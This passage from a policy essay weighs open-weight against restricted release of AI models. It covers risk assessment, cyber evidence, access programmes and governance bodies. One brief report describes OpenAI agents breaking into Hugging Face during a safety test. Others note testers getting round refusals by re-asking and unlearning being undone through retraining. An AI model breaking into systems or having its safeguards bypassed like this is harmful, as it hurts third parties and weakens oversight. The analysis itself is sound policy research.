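5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it does not by itself show that open weights increase it. The gaps help explain why the debate had been so heated. One group of researchers had shown that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, while others pointed out that the same information was on the internet.

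They analyzed two threats in full and reached opposite conclusions. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model adapted to a particular victim let non-experts make them easily, sometimes on a phone. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had scanning tools, there was no known case of criminals succeeding at this with open models, and defenders could use the same models.

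That second judgement describes the models of early 2024. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The researchers stated both assumptions, as their method requires. Both now look doubtful, so anyone who cites the paper to show that open models pose little cyber risk is misusing it.

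The result also depends on the assessor's baseline. The flaw-finding model may look dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with a rival's model that anyone can already download. If the baseline is hosted access to the same model, the added risk depends on how well the provider's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well. Assessors should therefore state their baseline, and preferably use more than one.

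The baseline also moves, because every release becomes part of what already exists. Tse and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can compound. If ten releases in a row each raise expected losses by 5 per cent, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet expected losses end up 63 per cent higher. One remedy is to also measure risk against a fixed baseline, such as the state of things two years earlier.

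Tse and colleagues add that an assessor must judge an open-weight model by what a skilled, well-funded group could turn it into by retraining it. Researchers have shown that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can defeat leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. The harm also depends on a society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. The same model might be tolerable in a country with well-funded hospitals but not in a poorer one, and an open release makes it available in both at once.

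Kapoor and colleagues say their method cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not compare the risk with the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of withholding it. It also covers only threats that someone has thought of.

### An invented example with numbers

The following figures are invented. A developer can either release a model widely or limit access to vetted users. Amounts are in millions of dollars over the life of the model and include only what the release adds to the existing situation.

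| | Wide release | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | 200 | 60 |
| Benefit to users | 500 | 250 |
| Expected loss to third parties | 900 | 100 |
| Part of that loss the developer pays (5 per cent) | 45 | 5 |
| **Result for the developer** | **155** | **55** |
| **Result for society** | **−200** | **210** |

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. An expected loss of $900 million could come from a 9 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster, or from 9,000 near-certain break-ins costing $100,000 each.

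The developer's earnings minus its payments are 200 − 45 = 155 for wide release and 60 − 5 = 55 for limited access, so it prefers wide release. For society as a whole, total gains minus total losses are 200 + 500 − 900 = −200 for wide release and 60 + 250 − 100 = 210 for limited access. The developer's payments do not change these totals because they only move money from the developer to the victims.

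The developer's interest differs from society's because it bears only a small part of the loss, not because anyone in the example is careless or dishonest. If *s* is the share it pays, limited access becomes more profitable for the developer when 60 − 100*s* is greater than 200 − 900*s*, which means when *s* exceeds 17.5 per cent. A law that made developers pay a fifth of such losses would align this developer's interest with society's, provided that victims could prove which model the attacker had used.

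The ranking reverses if similar tools already circulate, so that criminals gain much less from the new model and wide release adds an expected loss of only $200 million. The sum for society from wide release is then 200 + 500 − 200 = 500, well above the 210 for limited access. Even if limited access caused no loss, its figure would rise only to 310. With the other original figures unchanged, society does better from wide release whenever the loss it causes is below $490 million, so the decision can depend entirely on an estimate of marginal risk.

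If existing tools can do most of the attackers' work, they can probably do much of the honest users' work too, so the $500 million estimate of the benefit may be too high. Wide release would still be the better choice if users gained more than $210 million from it. An assessor who counts only the harm beyond what existing tools make possible, but counts the full benefit, will favour release too often.

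Third parties also do worse under wide release even after the reversal. They lose $190 million after the developer's payments, compared with $95 million under limited access. The developer and users together gain an extra $385 million, so they could compensate the victims in full and still be better off. Unless someone makes them pay, the victims have good reason to object to the decision, even if it has the greater net benefit to society. Adding up dollars also treats a $100 loss the same for a poor patient as for a software company, although the patient will miss the money more.

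### Measured and suspected harm

Real assessments have to use patchy evidence to estimate the loss to third parties. The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, and some of it comes from tests of what models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. Its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker had to complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

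One of the models, GLM-5.2, got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older, but did not complete the attack. The other, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did less well. It occasionally refused tasks in a separate set of shorter tests, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply best to poorly guarded organisations.

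Another test concerned the period after programmers publish a fix for a software flaw but before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw, and even careful users are exposed because they cannot install the update until it is released. According to *Open-weight models*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress, researchers found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the web browser Firefox into attacks. It produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

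Criminals do use such tools. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack with little human help (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers originally developed these frameworks to check their clients' defences. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and scale and lower costs largely to the frameworks in combination with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

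Illegal resellers sell access to hosted models, so some of the harm comes from models that nobody can download. The NCSC did not say how many attackers use resold access and how many use open models. The split matters for decisions about access, because restricting open weights will achieve little if most attackers use resold access, and better vetting by companies that host models will achieve little if most use open models.

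The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools still add risk, because a break-in that any competent criminal could have attempted does far more damage when software can attempt it on thousands of organisations overnight. This marginal risk lies mostly in the number of attacks and their low cost, which a test of a model's most impressive skill will not measure.

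Japan has published unusually detailed figures on leaks of personal data, which companies must report to a government commission within days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary count of 2,094 incidents between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Monthly reports stayed below 200 until June, rose over the summer, and reached 830 in the first 16 days of October. Most of the October incidents affected fewer than 100,000 people each, but four affected more than 10 million. About 260 million records have leaked since April, more than twice the population of Japan.

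The rise in reports has been measured, but AI's part in it is suspected rather than established. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, so the 830 reports may come from fewer than 830 attacks. The suspicion about AI is plausible because, according to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, the language used to make Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, report a similar wave in South Korea. Paganini (2026), in *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI*, concludes from three cases that AI helped the attackers work on a larger scale, but that old systems and weak security remained key to their success.

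None of this shows how many attacks would have failed without an open-weight model, which is the number needed to calculate marginal risk. The tests show that open models can do some of the work, and the NCSC's warning shows that attackers use them. An assessor could reasonably estimate the added loss at well above zero, but should give a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

The evidence is clearer about who suffers. The NCSC says that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, but good practice takes money and staff. In *Cyber chief*, a statement from the same month, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed through longstanding weaknesses. A small clinic that has put off replacing its computers for ten years is in a much worse position than a bank. Its patients are worse off still, because they can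 never make a leaked medical record secret again.

### What defenders lose from a restriction

Withholding a model also causes harm, though this harm is harder to see. A break-in that a better tool would have prevented looks like any other break-in, and nobody reports it to a commission as a harm caused by restricted access.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gives some evidence of what defenders stand to lose without access to good models. It quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's head credited AI with letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Software makers without that access, and their customers, miss this improvement.

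Giving vetted users access to hosted models solves only part of the problem, because a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to send its internal records to an outside company during a cyberattack. Tse and colleagues expect defenders who run open-weight models on their own machines to respond faster and depend less on a few providers. Hosted providers also have trouble telling defence from attack. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, looking for software flaws is not in itself misuse, so a provider that blocks suspicious requests will also block some honest ones. Restrictions also affect people unequally, because a criminal can go to an illegal reseller while a volunteer who fails the vetting gets no access.

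Defenders may gain less from a release than attackers do. An attacker needs only one flaw and can exploit it immediately. A defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and get everyone to install it, and the Firefox experiment suggests that the published repair can help attackers. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. This is a reason to give defenders access before everyone else. But the choice of defenders then becomes very important, because a programme that admits only large companies will leave the volunteers and small hospitals little better protected than before.

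### How long a head start lasts

Restricting the best closed models protects people only until an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI calls this interval preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed models. Its length depends on what you measure.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of today's leading open models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched their overall scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes better weights; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found an average lag for early 2026 that matches Mozilla's estimate of about four months.

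For cyberattacks the lag appears to be longer. In October 2026, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A few months earlier, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind when the questions were public but eight to ten months behind when they were secret. Perhaps some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions.

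All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Developers of closed models may have reached the same level earlier in private, so their real lead could be longer. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

For the flaw-finding model, an assessor should use the cyber estimates, which suggest a head start of around half a year. A large software company can fix a thousand flaws in that time, but a hospital can't replace equipment that runs on software its maker no longer supports. A restriction could prevent a great deal of harm if it comes with money and technicians for such hospitals, but if it just delays the release, it may only postpone the harm.

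### Gaining use without gaining control

Harm and benefit are hard to estimate, but one can at least express them in a common unit. Control is different because a group can gain a lot from a model while losing control over its own affairs. Suppose a clinic starts using a hosted model to write letters. The model is useful, so the clinic connects it to its appointment system and then to its patient records. After two years, nobody remembers how to run the clinic without it. The provider can now raise the price or change what the model refuses to do, and the clinic will put up with much more than it would have on the first day.

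Wider use also gives the provider more power, even when the company sincerely wants to offer its model to the whole world. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers can improve their models with user feedback and usage records, which open developers generally do not have. A better model attracts more users, who supply more feedback. The provider alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, and that decision affects more people as its customer base grows.

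The effect is weaker where customers can easily switch. If five providers offer similar models and the clinic can change from one to another in an afternoon, none of them has much power over it, however many people use AI. An assessor should therefore find out how hard it would be for each group to switch providers, which can't be inferred from the number of users alone.

Open weights change some of these powers and leave others where they were.

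| Power | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| To decide what the model refuses | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| To see what users ask | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| To end the use of this version | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| To supply the computing power | The provider, or a cloud company it rents from | The user, or a cloud company |
| To build a better version | The provider | Anyone with enough money, chips and skill |

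Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, gives examples of people who gained the ability to both use and control AI models. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without signal. No provider can switch these models off or decide that the language is not worth supporting. However, these models are small and specialised, and their owners do not need a large data centre to run them.

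For the largest models, "whoever runs the copy" is often a company that hosts it for others. Its customers are nearly as dependent as those of a closed provider, although they can usually switch to another host of the same model. But hosts need computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate does not cover all chips, and another Epoch AI post puts the share at about two-thirds, but both show that concentration is high and rising.

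Even leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from these companies, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also finds that the top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power. This leaves capacity that others could rent for now, though the laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

Critics of open AI, including David Widder and colleagues, have pointed out this concentration. Kapoor and colleagues, who are generally more favourable to open weights, cite this work and accept the point. They expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products with AI, but think they are unlikely to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing. The cost of training is also a barrier. They estimate that training Llama 2, a family of open models that was already several months old, would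 have cost about $6 million in early 2024.

The critics are right that publishing weights does not break up the industry, and a government that relies on it to do so will probably be disappointed. But open weights do give users more control. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented computer can move it to another company's machines, while the customer of a hosted model can't take the model along. Lasting control over one version can be valuable to a clinic or a broadcaster whose needs change slowly, even if the developer keeps the next version closed.

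## Developers: choosing how widely to release a model

The invented company with the flaw-finding model closely resembles a real case. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic gave access to eleven organisations it named as launch partners and to more than 40 others, but not to the public.

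A developer deciding how widely to release a model is in an unusually strong position. It has run the tests, so it knows more about the model than anyone who might object. It also benefits from the result, through sales or a reputation for restraint. The people who stand to lose usually hear about the decision afterwards. Customers can leave and a government can intervene, but others who are affected, such as a hospital's patients, can seldom overrule the decision. The developer's judgement may still be good, but outsiders cannot tell unless they know how it made each step of the decision.

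### From the first test to withdrawal

The developer first tests what the model can do, and it generally writes its own protocol defining which results would be alarming. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish such protocols, and four more joined later. In testing, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

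Testing is a small burden compared with the damage a bad release can do, but it can also cause harm. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

The developer then chooses a form of access. For a model with dangerous abilities, it has roughly six options.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
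|---|---|---|
| Keep the model private | No outsider can misuse it | Defenders gain nothing, and the developer alone has the ability |
| Invite a few partners | Quick, and easy to supervise | The developer picks the winners |
| Vet anyone who applies | Reaches defenders the developer has never heard of | Some criminals pass and some honest people fail |
| Sell only results, such as repairs | Users cannot steer the model towards an attack | Users cannot ask for anything the product does not offer |
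| Offer it to everyone with safeguards | Most people get most of the benefit | Safeguards fail, and also block honest work |
| Publish the weights | Lasting access that no company can end | Nobody can withdraw it |

A developer can combine these options, and Anthropic has used all but the last for its Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells the same underlying model to the public under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

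A developer that vets users must decide who is eligible. Stricter conditions keep out more criminals, but also more of the volunteers and small hospitals that need help most. The developer must also monitor what users do. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for this purpose. A security team may therefore have to trust the developer with descriptions of flaws the team has not yet fixed.

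Finally, the developer can widen access or withdraw it. Publishing the weights is the only choice it can never reverse, but hosted access is only partly reversible, because a banned user keeps any attack programs the model has already written. Withdrawal also hurts honest users who rely on the model, as it did in June 2026, when a US government order interrupted Mythos customers' access. Starting with narrow access and widening it in stages is therefore sensible, as long as the developer does eventually widen it.

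### GPT-2, LLaMA and structured access

OpenAI tried this approach with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 it published only a small version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, recalls that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, feared that such technology would soon serve "disinformation or propaganda". In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, so that people could assess each version before the next came out. It also shared the larger versions early with selected partners. Two Brown University students published their own reproduction of the full model in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

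Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was obviously "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt. He is probably right that releasing the full model in February 2019 would have done little harm. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, because OpenAI did not know this at the time and the public lost little by waiting nine months. The episode is also weak evidence about today's models, which can do far more than write a plausible paragraph, as GPT-2 could. Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of serious flaws in software that people use.

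Staged release eventually gives everyone the weights, so it helps only if fears about the model prove unfounded or society can prepare in time. Vetting who can download a model does not solve this problem, because a single leak can make the restriction pointless, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. In July of that year, Meta let almost anyone who accepted its licence download the next version, Llama 2.

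In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative he called structured access. It combines hosted access with controls on what each user may do, and the developer can tighten or relax those controls as it learns more.

Supporters of open release object that structured access makes the developer a permanent gatekeeper. The developer can refuse a competitor, a critic or a whole country, and researchers can study only what it lets them see. Structured access seems the better choice for a dangerous ability that defenders need time to prepare for. But instead of deciding once whether to release a model, the developer must make thousands of smaller decisions about who can use it, and it needs rules for these that applicants can understand and challenge.

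### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview was called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic did not name the other organisations in the programme, saying only that they built or maintained critical software infrastructure. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

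Anthropic published no threshold for admission and no general application procedure, although maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. A company that was left out while its rival was admitted had no published standard to check its own case against. This is understandable for the first weeks of an emergency, because Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, and an open call would have taken time and told attackers what was coming.

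On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to a newspaper report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic explained its choice more clearly this time, saying that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet security requirements before using the model.

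Choosing partners by the number of people who depend on them makes sense if the aim is to fix the most widely used software first. A regional hospital could never qualify, but it would benefit when the makers of its software fixed their products, if it installed the updates. The rule works less well for software that only hospitals use, because a flaw there might affect far fewer people but could cause some of them to miss an operation.

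The early results support the case for a head start. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and repairing them. Credits for a flaw-finding model do not directly pay volunteers for that work, and the credits in April were worth 25 times as much as the donations. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. This fund was also in credits, but it was partly for repairs.

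Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the next stage, in which business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not give the model instructions. Anthropic reasoned that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Other security companies would build the model into their products on the same principle.

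### Applying to Anthropic

In October, Anthropic began letting most users apply for access instead of needing an invitation. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models, now includes Mythos models and has three tiers. The table summarizes the October 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team tests a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

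| Tier | Who can apply | What they must provide | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, business details if applying for an organisation, a description of the security work, basic account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation, and background checks on staff | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
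| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test them, and of work the tier below does not allow | Up to 25 | None |

These criteria are much better than April's. Applicants can see which documents count, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can instead apply with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of work. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software can apply for the lowest tier, but only with a paid account. This opening came about six months after Glasswing launched, which is roughly the head start that the cyber estimates suggest.

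The top tier is less open. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, and newcomers face the longest review of any tier. But Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members, which it had picked by invitation, into this tier.

A refused applicant may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic especially recommends this to people whose circumstances have changed or who have stronger evidence. Reapplying does little for someone who thinks Anthropic misjudged their original evidence, because the programme's rules describe no appeal and do not promise reasons for a refusal. On a separate page about identity checks, Anthropic says it may look at a person's records to review an appeal, so it evidently has some appeal procedure for those checks. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

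### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI, by contrast, opened its procedure to individuals from the beginning. In February 2026, it announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Users could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. People whose accounts OpenAI's safety checks had restricted could regain access to the model this way. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI hoped that very few users would need to join.

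OpenAI soon added a second requirement. In April the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI said it aimed to "democratize access" to its security tools, yet still asked people to fill in an extra form for the best ones. By June the programme had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on test systems. OpenAI decided who got each level by weighing identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can show that it meets this last criterion more easily than a technician who looks after three clinics, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much weight the criterion carries. OpenAI did say that buying its products would not guarantee access to the specialised model.

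In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* announced that the company had reorganised the programme into two tiers within a larger project called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to their work, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to protect the account from theft. OpenAI excludes people under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its powerful GPT-6 Astra model keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, so only Red users get fewer refusals from it.

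OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks will not stop all misuse. They will also stop some legitimate use, and a person whom OpenAI wrongly refuses can do very little about it. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it, though the system sometimes offers another attempt. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had refused access even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic had accepted the researcher immediately, and OpenAI had accepted a colleague on the same team. A support representative replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals".

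OpenAI acknowledges that it removed individual Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification. It apologises, but it asked these users to apply again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. One of them reports in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the new check found them ineligible after more than a month of approved use, and that support could not change the result.

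A few forum complaints cannot show how often such mistakes happen, and some of the people complaining may have been rightly refused. But OpenAI's own instructions confirm the more important point, that a user with a good case has nobody to appeal to.

### Who gains from being early

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these programmes give AI companies a new kind of power, because access to their models has become a competitive advantage in the security business. The list of Glasswing partners supports this complaint. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and rivals without Mythos had to compete with them using weaker tools. Amazon and Google, also partners, are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic later planned to build Mythos into partners' products, which gave those partners something new to sell. Under its rules, anyone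 else who wants to serve customers with the model needs separate approval.

Developers can also benefit from restricting access to their models. RUSI points out that a company that gives the US government early access may find it easier to win government contracts, and that trusted-partner status can be valuable in itself. Calling a model too dangerous for the public is also good advertising for its abilities.

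The security case for early access is nevertheless strong, because defenders need longer to repair a flaw than attackers need to use it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, but that estimate may have been too long. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent later that month on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. One company's restriction therefore gives defenders only limited time, which is a reason to give the model first to those who can protect the most people with it.

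This justifies some early admissions much better than others. When the Linux Foundation or Apple repairs its software, everyone who uses that software benefits. When a bank repairs its own systems, mainly the bank and its customers benefit. When a security firm uses the model to improve a product, only the product's buyers benefit. A developer could reduce the unfair advantage without giving up the head start by admitting organisations like the Linux Foundation and Apple first, and by requiring the others to share the flaws they find in common software. Glasswing partners share information only "to the extent they're able".

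### How a developer can bind itself

A developer that writes its own rules can change them, so its promises about access are more credible if someone else can enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given power to a body that is supposed to put the company's mission before profit, and both have promised to let outsiders inspect their work. They also plan to create an industry authority with Google. The table shows what powers each arrangement has. Its entries for the two company bodies are based on the rules Anthropic described in 2023 and those OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

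| Arrangement | Who appoints its members | What it can block | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic chose the first trustees; trustees choose their successors | No release directly; it elects a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually most of them | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without its consent |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Its safety committee can halt a release; the foundation can also replace the company's directors | No shareholder on a release, though state attorneys general supervise the foundation |
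| Outside evaluators | The developer engages them | Nothing; they can report what they find | The developer, which sets the risk thresholds |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided; a working group is considering candidates | Undecided | Undecided; no government body would oversee it |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which gives them some independence from its investors. But their power works slowly. If they disagreed with the list of Glasswing partners, they could appoint directors who might decide differently next time, and in a serious dispute they could remove directors they had appointed, but they could not take a name off the list themselves. Their power is better suited to questions about the company's general direction than to a decision that takes effect in a week.

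On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more direct power, because its safety committee can stop a model before release. But when the structure began, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control. Formal power can also fail when people refuse to accept it. In November 2023 the board of what was then OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left instead. A safety committee that wanted to block a very profitable model should expect similar pressure.

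Outside evaluators can at least tell the public whether a developer is keeping its word. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, welcome this but object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival or another government if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they judge by. The terms of access also matter, because an evaluator who can read every internal test but needs permission to publish has much less influence than one who can speak freely. RUSI notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it.

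OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would write common rules on how companies test a model before release, how they report safety incidents, and who may work as an outside auditor. The rules would not cover who gets access to a model, though the authority could presumably take that on later.

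The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan lost support within the US government. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that self-regulation works at FINRA only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it, and that the new authority would have no such supervisor. This is the most serious weakness in the plan. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and the commission can reject its rules and reverse its penalties. An AI company that disliked a ruling by the new authority might ignore it or leave.

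The authority could also disadvantage competitors. 李 reports that it would define which models count as frontier models and need evaluation, and that some people fear it will shut out rivals, especially open-weight developers. Meta and many of those developers would probably not face the first round of evaluations. That would spare them some costs, but it may also leave them with no say while others write the standards. Candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include the head of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but the board member would have to judge a company that his own foundation controls.

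Of these arrangements, only the OpenAI Foundation can now stop a particular release, and it chooses its own members. The people who would bear the risks do not appoint anyone to any of them. A few companies have consulted the public on other questions, but so far developers decide for themselves who gets access unless a government steps in.

### A minimum standard for a fair access programme

A developer can keep the final decision and still treat applicants fairly. RUSI asks who sets the tiers in a tiered access programme, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. A programme needs at least four things to answer these questions properly.

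1. **Published criteria.** The developer states who may apply, what evidence it accepts, how many places there are and which countries it excludes. It also says whether a government takes part in the decision.
2. **Reasons.** A refused applicant learns which criterion he or she failed to meet. The developer may withhold details that would help a criminal deceive it, but “ineligible” is not a reason.
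3. **Appeal.** Someone who did not make the first decision looks at the case again by a fixed date and can reverse the result. For the most valuable tiers, this person should work outside the company.
4. **Review dates.** Each restriction ends on a stated date unless the developer renews it and explains why. For cyber abilities, six months would be reasonable, because open-weight models may have caught up by then.

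An invented example shows why appeals matter. Suppose that 10,000 honest people and 100 criminals apply, and that the check wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the honest applicants and correctly refuses 90 per cent of the criminals. It refuses 500 honest people and 90 criminals, so about 85 per cent of those refused are honest. If everyone refused appeals, and a second, independent check clears 90 per cent of the honest applicants and 10 per cent of the criminals, the appeals admit 450 honest people and 9 criminals, in addition to the 10 criminals who passed the first check.

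Whether this is a good trade depends on the tier. For a model that helps people repair their own software, 450 more defenders are probably worth the extra risk. For one that can attack power grids, admitting 9 more criminals could be a disaster, so an appeal should require stronger evidence than the first application did, even if the process takes months.

Developers may object that these requirements are slow and expensive. Two of them add almost no delay or expense, since a company needs criteria anyway and setting a date is easy. Giving reasons and hearing appeals takes staff time, but reviewers need to hear only from the applicants they refuse. In an emergency such as the first weeks of Glasswing, a developer could reasonably admit a few partners without meeting any of the requirements, provided it announces when the ordinary rules will begin.

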